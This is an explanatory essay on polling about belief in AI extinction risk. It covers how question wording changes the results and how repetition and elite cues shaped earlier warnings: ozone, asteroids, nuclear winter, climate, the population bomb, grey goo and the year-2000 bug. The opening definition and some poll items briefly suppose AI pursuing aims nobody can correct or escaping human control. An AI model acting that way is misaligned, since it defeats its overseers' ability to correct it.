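# How repetition and elite cues move public belief in AI extinction risk

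## What polls about AI extinction measure

AI extinction risk is the claim that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, either because systems more capable than people pursue aims that nobody can correct, or because somebody uses such systems to cause a catastrophe. For decades the claim appeared mainly in science fiction and the work of a few researchers. Since 2014 scientists, technology executives and politicians have made it increasingly often and to larger audiences. In the spring of 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development, and pollsters began asking ordinary people directly whether they feared the end of humanity.

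Whether the public has come to believe that AI could cause human extinction is a separate question from whether repetition or prominent people changed its mind. A rise in belief during years of loud warnings would not show which of these caused it, because much else changed in those years. For example, millions of people began using AI products. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The gap by age was similar (60% of adults under 30, 30% of those 65 and older), and younger people may also be the heavier users.

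The repetition effect, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, is the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has encountered it before. The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A repeated statement is easier to take in, and readers who don't know why it feels easier can mistake the ease for a sign that the statement is true. On this account, repetition can increase belief without a new argument or a trusted speaker. If repetition has moved belief in AI extinction risk, belief should have risen most among the people who encountered the claim most often, whoever they heard it from.

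An elite cue is a signal of where a prominent person or group stands, which people use to form their own view. Few people can judge for themselves whether a future machine might escape human control, so they look to the views of a famous scientist, a company founder or a president they voted for. A cue's effect depends on what the audience thinks of the speaker, so the same warning can make one listener more likely to believe the claim and another less likely. A denial from a trusted figure should lower belief, just as a warning from one should raise it. In polls, elite cues would tend to appear as a widening gap in belief between groups that trust different people.

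In ordinary news, repetition and elite cues come together because hundreds of outlets repeat a famous scientist's warning. Polls can show whether belief moved, when, and in which groups, but separating the two effects requires experiments that vary one cause and hold the other constant. The choice of question matters a great deal in both polls and experiments on this subject.

### Concern, likelihood and priority

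Extinction concern is the share of people who tell a pollster they are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race. Perceived likelihood is how probable people say that outcome is. Issue priority is whether they rank AI among the problems that matter most to them, for example when voting. A person who thinks extinction from AI is improbable can still be very concerned because the stakes are so high, and someone who thinks it is likely can still vote based on other issues, such as grocery prices.

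In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each was. For AI the two results were close, with 46% at least somewhat concerned and 44% calling it at least somewhat likely, but the two measures don't always match. For an act of God, the figures were 42% concerned and 62% likely, presumably because many believers expect such an end without dreading it. The gap is wider still between thinking extinction from AI is likely and ranking AI as a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

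### How the form of the question changes the answer

The concern question that journalists quote most often dates from early April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned, if at all, they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ...". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

Respondents had just answered two questions that could have raised that number, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about the proposed pause, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov rebuilt the questionnaire within days. The second version began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, set AI beside eight other threats, moved the pause question to after the extinction questions, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race (10% did, and they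 skipped the concern question). This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. This is good evidence that the earlier questions did not produce the figure.

The second poll also found that more people reported concern about human extinction when a question named a cause. Before any cause was mentioned, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending, compared with 46% when asked about AI and 66% when asked about nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because extinction by AI is one way for humanity to end and can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a specific, easily pictured event more probable than the general one that includes it.

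A question that forces people to choose among threats gives a much lower figure. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of eleven threats and asked them to select up to three, if any, that they thought were the most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and a meteor or asteroid with 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, one point more than volcanoes and tsunamis.

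Ten weeks later, the figure for AI was 53% in a poll with fieldwork by the same company. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults "How likely do you think it is" that each of five predictions about AI "will come true at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity", which 20% called very likely and 34% somewhat likely (the published total of 53% reflects rounding).

The 16% and 53% results come from different kinds of questions, so they don't show a jump in one autumn. A pick-three question measures how people rank threats, so someone who gives AI an even chance of ending humanity will still leave it out if three other threats look worse. A rating question lets people call every threat likely. For example, 25% of Americans in the 2023 ratings were at least somewhat concerned that aliens would end the human race, but 2% picked aliens when respondents had to choose three threats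 in 2025.

Both forms suggest AI to the respondent. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys public attitudes, used an open-ended question instead. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to "please list three things that you think would be most likely" to cause "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting, about 9% named AI or robots. Climate change was the most common answer at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%.

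YouGov's pick-three question had given AI about 17% in Britain in 2023, so removing the prompt seems to cut the figure roughly in half. The comparison is a little stronger than it looks, because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while people shown YouGov's list appear to have chosen about two on average. That should have made the list percentages lower across the board. Climate change was lower on the list (38%, against 58% unprompted), but AI was higher. Rethink Priorities tentatively offered two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it and keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The difference matters for a study of repetition, since in the first case a pollster's list has a small part of the effect of a headline, and in the second it only makes people more willing to name a risk they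 had already thought of.

The results of open-ended surveys also depend on which answers the researchers count as AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, has asked the public a similar question since December 2022, requesting three events "in order of probability". It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

### Probability or badness

A more basic problem is that the phrase "how concerned are you about the possibility" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, which ran an American survey in April 2023 partly to check YouGov's, pointed out that respondents could take the question in at least three ways: how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. On the second reading, "very concerned" is a reasonable answer even for someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million.

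Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and extinction separately. It asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It also asked how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction in the next 10 years and in the next 50. It then adjusted the answers statistically to match the make-up of the US population.

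An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Nine per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". When asked to choose the most likely cause of extinction from five options, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

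The gap between Rethink Priorities' 22% and YouGov's 44%, in the same country and the same month, has several possible sources. YouGov set no time limit, so its respondents could have been thinking as far ahead as the year 3000. The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", and some people who chose it might have chosen "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale. Rethink Priorities' worry question isn't directly comparable to YouGov's concern question either, because it covered every bad effect of AI, including lost jobs, and never mentioned extinction. Most respondents still reported little worry, which is if anything more telling because they had a much wider range of things to worry about.

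Results also differ when a survey asks for a number. In a different survey of Americans, Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. It is unclear whether someone who puts the risk at 15% would choose "somewhat likely" or "not very likely".

| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Say how concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
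| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Say how likely this was, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Say how likely it was within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Say how likely it was within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Choose the single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |
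| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 | Write down three causes with no list | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Choose up to three causes from a list | 16% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, US, October 2025 | Rate the prediction that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |

### Agreement bias and answers made up on the spot

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements out of politeness, haste or lack of a firm view. It is strongest when people respond to a single statement with no alternative beside it. The October 2025 question comes close to that form, and other answers in the same Yahoo/YouGov survey give reason to suspect agreement bias. In that survey, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least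 24% must therefore have called both predictions likely. Both could be true, since AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than people, but few respondents are likely to have drawn that distinction.

Answers to the preceding question reveal a second mismatch. Only 47% said AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than the 53% who thought it likely to destroy humanity. These results can be partly reconciled. "Somewhat likely" is a weak phrase, and a person can think destruction is a real danger while expecting good and bad to balance out. People could also answer "not sure" about the overall effect, and 13% did, whereas the answers to the destruction question add up to 100% without a "not sure" group. Even so, the 53% is the least reliable number in the table and should not be treated as the share of Americans who expect to be wiped out.

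Other respondents form an opinion only when they are asked. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction will still pick an answer, and may pick a different one next week. Rethink Priorities called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and said that it needed further work to rule them out. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, deals with the problem partly by offering a "not sure" option. Eileen Yam, its director of science and society research, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that a third of Americans chose this option when Pew asked whether AI would harm or benefit them personally. She likened them to undecided voters. Pew also asked people to describe the risks of AI in their own words, and a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People who improvise an answer about killer machines may therefore be drawing on decades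 of films rather than on any recent warning.

The concern question is still useful. If people simply agreed with every threat they were asked about, AI would have scored about the same as aliens in 2023, but it scored 21 points higher. Improvised opinions also matter to the argument, because people without a settled view are the most likely to be swayed by a familiar phrase or a famous name.

### When a difference between two polls is a change

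A poll's margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone can move the result, normally at 95% confidence. When two separate polls give different figures, chance has had two opportunities to produce the gap, so the margin on the change is wider than the margin on either poll. The two errors are independent, and independent errors add as squares:

$$m_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

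If two polls each have a margin of error of ±4 points, the margin of error for the change between them is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points. A move from 46% to 53% would exceed that margin, but a move from 46% to 50% would not. For two polls at ±3 points, the margin is about 4.2 points.

A poll's published margin of error generally applies to a result near 50% in the full sample. The margin is smaller for small shares. The August 2025 poll had a published margin of ±3.8 percentage points, but the margin for the 16% who picked AI was about ±2.8. Subgroups have larger margins. For a group that makes up a quarter of the sample, the margin is roughly twice that of the full sample, so a change among young people or one party's supporters has to be about twice as large to be distinguishable from sampling error.

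The formula covers only chance error and assumes that the pollster drew people at random. YouGov recruits from a panel of volunteers and weights the answers to resemble the population. Many surveys on AI do less. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined how 112 studies had found their respondents and reported that 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments.

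A poll's margin of error doesn't account for changes in question wording. Two 2026 polls with different wording give opposite impressions of how American concern about AI has changed since 2023, when the figure was 46%. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from a survey in February and March, found 41% concerned about the end of the human race, but the question asked about "a technology" instead of AI. The 5-point difference from 2023 might therefore exceed the margin of error without showing a decline in concern about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned, but its question asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is far easier to be concerned about than AI actually ending the human race.

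Repeating a question with identical wording removes much of the effect of wording from measured changes in opinion. If a phrase raises reported concern by ten points in both polls, the difference between them is unaffected. The effects of a pollster's methods, such as where it finds respondents, how it weights them and whether it lets them say they don't know, also cancel out if the methods stay the same, but methods vary between pollsters. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities had offered a finer scale of answers. Rethink Priorities could not say for certain what had caused the gap.

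Measuring a trend requires the same pollster to repeat the same question, ideally in the same place in the questionnaire. Few polls on AI do this. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, and Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, also describes comparable figures as rare. In Britain, YouGov has repeated its pick-three question since 2016, when 5% chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). The nearest American equivalent is YouGov's concern question, which it asked in April 2023 and has repeated since.

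## Earlier warnings that moved from the fringe to the mainstream, 1968 to the 2010s

Pollsters have asked about extinction from AI for only a few years, too short a time to see how a warning fares over a generation, but older warnings have longer records. Warnings about ozone depletion, asteroid impact, nuclear winter and climate change won wide acceptance or at least a serious hearing. Warnings about the population bomb, grey goo (a nanotechnology scenario) and the year-2000 computer bug reached presidents, princes or front pages, then faded or lost credibility. Most of the seven concerned disasters well short of extinction, so they are a guide to how the public treats alarming claims in general but only a loose guide to AI.

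| Warning | Who raised it | Evidence or event that followed | Elite positions | Polls of the time | Warners' reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Industry resisted until 1988; leaders of left and right backed a treaty | Few before the treaty of 1987 | Nobel Prize, 1995 |
| Asteroid impact | Luis and Walter Alvarez and colleagues, 1980 | Crater in Mexico, 1991; comet struck Jupiter, 1994 | Congress and NASA backed a search; no organised opposition | Few; by 2018 most Americans wanted NASA to make tracking a top priority | High |
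| Nuclear winter | Paul Crutzen and John Birks, 1982; Carl Sagan and colleagues, 1983 | Milder models, 1986; Kuwaiti oil fires, 1991; new models, 2007 | Scientists and officials divided over its size and meaning | Many on nuclear war, few on the winter | Mixed |
| Climate change | James Hansen, 1988, on much older science | Continued warming | US parties close at first, then far apart | Worry rose and fell; party gap widened | Depends on the listener's party |
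| Population bomb | Paul Ehrlich, 1968 | Harvests outgrew population | President Nixon shared the concern; some economists denied it | About two-thirds of Americans called US population growth serious, 1971 | Poor with the public, better among scientists |
| Grey goo | Eric Drexler, 1986; Bill Joy, 2000 | None | Leading chemists and the Royal Society dismissed it | Most Britons had not heard of nanotechnology, 2004 | Drexler played the scenario down |
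| Year-2000 bug | Programmers from the 1970s; Peter de Jager, 1993 | 1 January 2000 passed quietly | Governments and auditors endorsed it; few sceptics | Awareness rose while expected harm fell | Experts still disagree; most Americans call it exaggerated |

### Ozone, asteroids and nuclear winter

The ozone warning is the clearest success. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. They had not measured any ozone loss, and manufacturers called the idea unproven. Americans bought fewer aerosols anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned the gases from most spray cans. The loss became visible in 1985, when the British Antarctic Survey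 reported that springtime ozone over its Halley station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to cut production of the gases, in September 1987. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0 the following March, and DuPont, the largest producer, promised the same month to stop making them. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had both supported the treaty, so conservative voters heard little from their own leaders that encouraged them to dismiss the chemistry. Having substitutes for the gases within reach also helped. Pollsters took little interest until the argument was nearly over, so it is impossible to say how much of the public's acceptance came before the ozone hole and how much after.

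The asteroid warning met even less opposition, because no one had a financial reason to oppose it. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported a worldwide layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks from the time when the dinosaurs died out. They proposed that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction. Astronomers who wanted to search for future impactors complained for years of a "giggle factor" among officials. The ridicule subsided after geologists identified the crater in Mexico in 1991 and telescopes recorded a comet hitting Jupiter in 1994. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might come dangerously close in 2028 and withdrew the warning about a day later, but NASA still committed that spring to finding 90% of the large near-Earth asteroids within ten years.

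Nobody can confirm a prediction of nuclear winter, or of extinction from AI, unless the catastrophe happens. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests after a nuclear war could darken the sky. Carl Sagan, already famous as a television astronomer, and four colleagues modelled the cooling and found that inland temperatures might fall far below freezing. Sagan presented the result in a Sunday newspaper supplement in October 1983, weeks before it appeared in a scientific journal. That November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and surveys before and after it found little change in people's views on nuclear policy. Most people already thought such a war would be terrible, so the warning was unlikely to change their views much.

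Scientists then argued over the size of the effect. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, which some called a nuclear autumn. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt harvests across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do that, and he later listed the forecast among his mistakes. Starting in 2007, studies using newer climate models revived the hypothesis by finding that even a regional nuclear war could cool the planet for years. A reader would therefore have judged the scientists who gave the warnings differently in 1984, 1992 and 2010.

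### The population bomb and grey goo

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by claiming that the battle to feed humanity was already lost and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. He repeated the claim on television for years, including in some twenty appearances on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*, and the book sold about two million copies. Richard Nixon told Congress in 1969 that population growth was among the gravest problems of the last third of the century. In a 1971 survey for a presidential commission, about two-thirds of Americans called population growth in their own country a serious problem. The warning thus met nearly every condition for persuasion in theories of repetition and elite cues, and the public apparently believed it.

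Population grew roughly as Ehrlich expected, but high-yield wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation raised harvests faster. Famines still killed people in the 1970s, for example in Bangladesh, but on a far smaller scale than he had described. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. They became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He would have won in many other decades of the century, so the bet proved less than people thought. A warner can evidently lose credibility with one audience and keep it with another. Critics of environmentalism came to use Ehrlich's name as shorthand for failed prophecy, but in 1990 he also won the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology.

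The grey goo warning failed earlier, before the public had much of an opinion. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that molecule-sized machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume all living matter. This scenario stayed among enthusiasts until April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used it in a magazine essay arguing that some research should stop. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* followed in 2002, and in 2003 British newspapers attributed fears of grey goo to Prince Charles, who later said he had never used the expression.

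Those famous names made little impression. In a 2004 survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, 29% of adults had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some definition. Most of the experts whom audiences would have trusted disagreed with the warning. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that self-copying machines of this kind were chemically impossible, and the Royal Society treated them as too remote to need regulation. These experts had a stake in the matter, because governments had begun to invest heavily in nanotechnology and a doomsday reputation threatened that funding. Drexler himself wrote in 2004 that useful molecular factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. After that, no prominent figure advocated the warning and no event supported it.

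### Climate change and the party leaders

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The greenhouse theory dated from the nineteenth century, but Hansen added evidence of record temperatures and was willing to state a firm conclusion on camera. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised that summer to act on the greenhouse effect, and Margaret Thatcher gave a speech on it in September.

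In 2001, when the polling firm Gallup first asked about the causes of rising temperatures, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats attributed them to pollution from human activities. By March 2026 the figures were 28% and 90%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 20 points to 62 (Gallup, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 2026).

The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about climate change rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to Gallup figures cited in Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*. The scientific case did not follow the same pattern, so something else must have moved the public. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tried to identify the cause in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012).

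Brulle and his colleagues first built a single measure of concern from scattered polls. Between January 2002 and December 2010, six polling organisations put 14 different questions to 84,086 people in 74 surveys. The researchers combined the answers using a method devised by the political scientist James Stimson, which compares each question only with earlier askings of the same question, so that differences in wording are not mistaken for changes in opinion. If agreement with one question rises from 40% to 44% and agreement with a harsher one from 20% to 22%, both have grown by a tenth, and the method treats them as signs of the same underlying shift. This produced an index with a value for each of 36 quarters.

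The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008, as Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate change* (2012) describes. It rose briefly in the second quarter of 2009, when the House of Representatives was debating a climate bill, and then settled at its old level. Most of the decline happened a year before hackers released climate scientists' private emails in November 2009, so the resulting scandal, which critics claimed had destroyed public trust, could not have caused it.

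Brulle and his colleagues then compared the index with five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and elite cues. They measured elite cues through press statements by members of Congress, votes on climate bills and the number of congressional hearings. They also controlled for the state of the economy, war deaths and the price of oil. Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Concern peaked while prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on legislation, and it fell as Republican votes against environmental bills reached record levels. Extreme weather and new research papers had no effect, though major reports and popular science magazines had a small one.

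Media coverage also mattered. The amount of coverage is a rough measure of how often people came across the claim, but it depended largely on what politicians did and on the economy, so the study cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of elite cues.

The study has a more serious weakness, which its authors put in a note. Concern in one quarter usually resembles concern in the quarter before. Analysts often allow for this by adding the previous value to the equation:

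$$C_t = a + b_1E_t + b_2M_t + b_3G_t + \dots + \rho\,C_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $C_t$ is concern in a given quarter, $E_t$ elite cues, $M_t$ media coverage, $G_t$ the economy, and $e_t$ the remainder. The coefficient $\rho$ measures how much of the previous quarter's concern carries over. When Brulle and colleagues included the previous quarter's concern, none of the other influences remained statistically significant. They left it out of their published models because methodologists have shown that it can wrongly suppress real effects in series like theirs. That choice is defensible, but with only 36 observations the main result depends on it. The recession also arrived just as the parties moved apart in 2008, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall in concern. And politicians read polls, so some of the influence may run from voters to leaders. The data support a strong association,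 but Jenkins made a bolder claim in the university's announcement, saying that leaders in Washington "are really driving public opinion".

In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), the political scientists Merkley and Stecula used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. Brulle's team had counted what politicians did, while Merkley and Stecula used a computer analysis of news stories to count the party messages that audiences were likely to encounter. Scepticism moved with those messages, and Democratic messages mattered most, even among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula concluded that Republicans had turned against climate science partly in reaction to hearing Democrats such as Al Gore champion it.

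Merkley and Stecula tested whether party cues could cause such a change by varying the cues shown to 3,000 Americans in a survey experiment. Because the cues were randomly assigned, politicians following the polls could not explain the results, which they took as support for their explanation. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and its users are younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. Participants also saw the cues only once, in a questionnaire, which is very different from following the news for twenty years.

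The two studies have different implications for anyone issuing a warning. According to Brulle, statements by Democrats helped raise concern in 2009, and Republican opposition did the damage. According to Merkley and Stecula, the Democratic statements did part of the damage. Both can be right, because a message can raise the national average by persuading Democrats and independents while hardening Republicans against it. Gallup's later figures fit this pattern. Between 2009–2016 and the period since 2017, the average share worrying a great deal rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents. Among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%, and in 2026 it was 6%.

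Some of this widening may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds. A Republican who worried about the climate in 2001 may have called himself an independent by 2026, and his departure would lower the Republican figure with no change in anyone's opinion. Polls that interview new people each year cannot detect this, though party switching would be hard-pressed to explain the whole gap. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were the most likely to doubt global warming, while attention to the news had no bearing on their doubts about evolution. People seem to accept their leaders' views more readily on a new, technical matter than on one their churches settled for them long ago.

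The finding that extreme weather makes no difference is less secure than the party result. Gallup found that in all three years when large majorities reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017), the share worrying a great deal about global warming was at least five points higher than the year before. This seems to contradict the weather finding, but three years is very little evidence, worry had been at a low of 25% in 2011, and the 2017 survey came weeks after Donald Trump took office.

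Americans' trust in climate warnings now divides by party. In 2026, 71% of Republicans told Gallup that the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, while 65% of Democrats said the news underestimates it. Among all adults, the share saying "exaggerated" fell from 41% to 32% in one year. Gallup suggested that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy might explain why more people now think the news underestimates the problem. If so, people warning about climate change gained credibility because the government changed, even though they had said nothing new.

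### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. Insiders knew about this for decades. Capers Jones, a former software researcher at IBM, told Columbia Engineering that the company was aware of it "pretty early" but that he paid it little attention until the 1990s because software had other date problems. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager described the danger in a trade newspaper under the headline "Doomsday 2000". By 1998 President Clinton had created a council to deal with it, and G8 leaders had it on their agenda.

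Gallup (1999) surveyed Americans five times in the last thirteen months, and the results are hard to reconcile with any simple theory of repetition.

| Share of US adults | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen or heard a great deal about the bug | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |

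The share of people expecting major problems fell by 27 points, several times the margin of error. If hearing about a danger were enough to make people believe in it, the first two rows would have risen together. But the news had changed. By late 1999 much of it concerned repairs, and in a companion report Gallup found that confidence in the federal government's readiness had grown from 68% in December 1998 to 81% in August 1999. Most people still believed in the bug, as the share expecting at least minor problems fell only from 85% to 77%. Repetition may well have convinced people that the fault existed, while official reassurance reduced the harm they expected from it.

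The stockpiling row shows the opposite trend, perhaps partly because Gallup read those respondents a list of precautions. When it asked other people to name their precautions unprompted, the share mentioning food barely changed between March and December (22% and 20%), although the share mentioning water rose from 12% to 20%. Some people presumably bought a few bottles as cheap insurance against something they did not expect.

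Very little broke at midnight on 1 January 2000. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, a retrospective essay, that everyone then claimed victory. The sceptics had predicted that little would go wrong, and the people in charge of the repairs said their work was the reason. People have argued over who was right ever since.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged that the roughly $100 billion the United States had spent was necessary given what anyone knew in 1998. It listed hundreds of small failures, including delayed Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, and noted that companies had no incentive to report others. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) defends the work from an engineer's perspective, using examples of systems that failed early or in tests. Martyn Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's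 international year-2000 work. In one of his examples, Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system locked everyone in or out. Thomas later described in Gulf Times a medical screening program that failed in January 2000, with the result that women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

The economist John Quiggin (2004), by contrast, argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the spending was wasted and that evidence of this existed before the deadline. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations moved into their 2000 financial year. No critical system failed in that period, so there was little reason to expect disaster from the rest. Quiggin also noted that those who had prepared least did not suffer noticeably more than the countries and companies that had spent billions. Italy's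 official committee first met in February 1999, Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and millions of small American firms waited to see what broke. He accepted that repairs had prevented some minor problems, but argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to fix faults as they appeared.

Defenders of the Y2K repairs replied that the unprepared countries used fewer computers. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission made this argument when a research company estimated that the exaggeration had cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. This explanation works for Vietnam but not very well for Italy. The Senate committee, which admitted it was surprised by the calm abroad, gave better explanations. Late starters could copy solutions that others had paid for, many did more in the last two months than anyone realised, and some turned their computer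 clocks back.

Thomas quotes a report that Kraft, the food company, checked 832 industrial controllers, found that about 83 used dates, and found faults in 4% of those, or three or four machines. Quiggin's side would call this number trivial, and Thomas's would reply that Kraft could not have known which machines were faulty without checking. The committee also noted that estimates of the failure rate for embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, fell from 2–3% to 0.001% during 1999. Real faults were therefore common in business software and rare in the machinery whose failure would have cut off power and water. On this evidence, the repairs prevented a great deal of nuisance and some harm, but the collapse described in the most alarming accounts was never likely. Neither man is a neutral judge, since Thomas sold the repairs and Quiggin had published sceptical columns before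 the date.

Quiggin explains the spending by the incentives managers faced. A manager who opposed the repairs had little to gain by being right and could lose his job or a lawsuit if he was wrong. Approving them carried no risk, because he could credit the work for a quiet New Year. The same incentives would have led executives to endorse the warning whatever they privately believed, so hundreds of endorsements gave the public a weaker signal than their number suggested.

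Public opinion about the Y2K warnings has reversed. On 2 January 2000, CBS News' *Poll* (2000) asked 707 adults why there had been so few problems, and 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% said the problems had not been serious in the first place. In January 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions. 14% chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed" and 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources". The later poll's wording is harsher, and some of its respondents were in primary school in 1999, but neither difference could plausibly explain so large a swing. No investigation in between had settled the matter in the sceptics' favour. People remembered that little had gone wrong but forgot the repair work, which few of them had seen.

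People's memories of their own fears faded too. Two weeks before the date, 29% of Americans told Gallup they were at least somewhat concerned. One day after it, 16% told CBS News they had been at least somewhat worried. In 2024, 32% of YouGov's respondents said they had been concerned themselves, while 72% said most others had been.

### What choosing famous cases does

People still write about these seven warnings because they are famous. The list omits warnings that nobody noticed, and there must have been many. It therefore cannot show how often repeated or well-connected warnings gain acceptance, and four successes in seven would be meaningless as a success rate.

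The features that the successful warnings share did not necessarily cause their success. Eminent scientists backed all four, but Ehrlich was an eminent scientist too, and a president was sympathetic to his warning. Nearly every government in the rich world supported the warning about the year-2000 bug. Such support therefore cannot explain why some warnings succeeded and others failed. Physical evidence is a more promising explanation, because the ozone hole, the Mexican crater and the warming were all detected after the warnings and supported them. But this explanation relies partly on hindsight. Those warnings were about real processes, which leave evidence, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the public was responding to the evidence or to the experts and headlines that came with it.

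How a warning is classified also depends on the date. A historian writing in 1971 would have listed the population bomb among the warnings that had gone mainstream. In 1992 nuclear winter would have looked discredited, and in the first week of January 2000 most Americans would have counted the year-2000 bug among the successes. A fair test would start with every predicted catastrophe that, say, the main newspapers reported in a given year, and follow all of them for decades.

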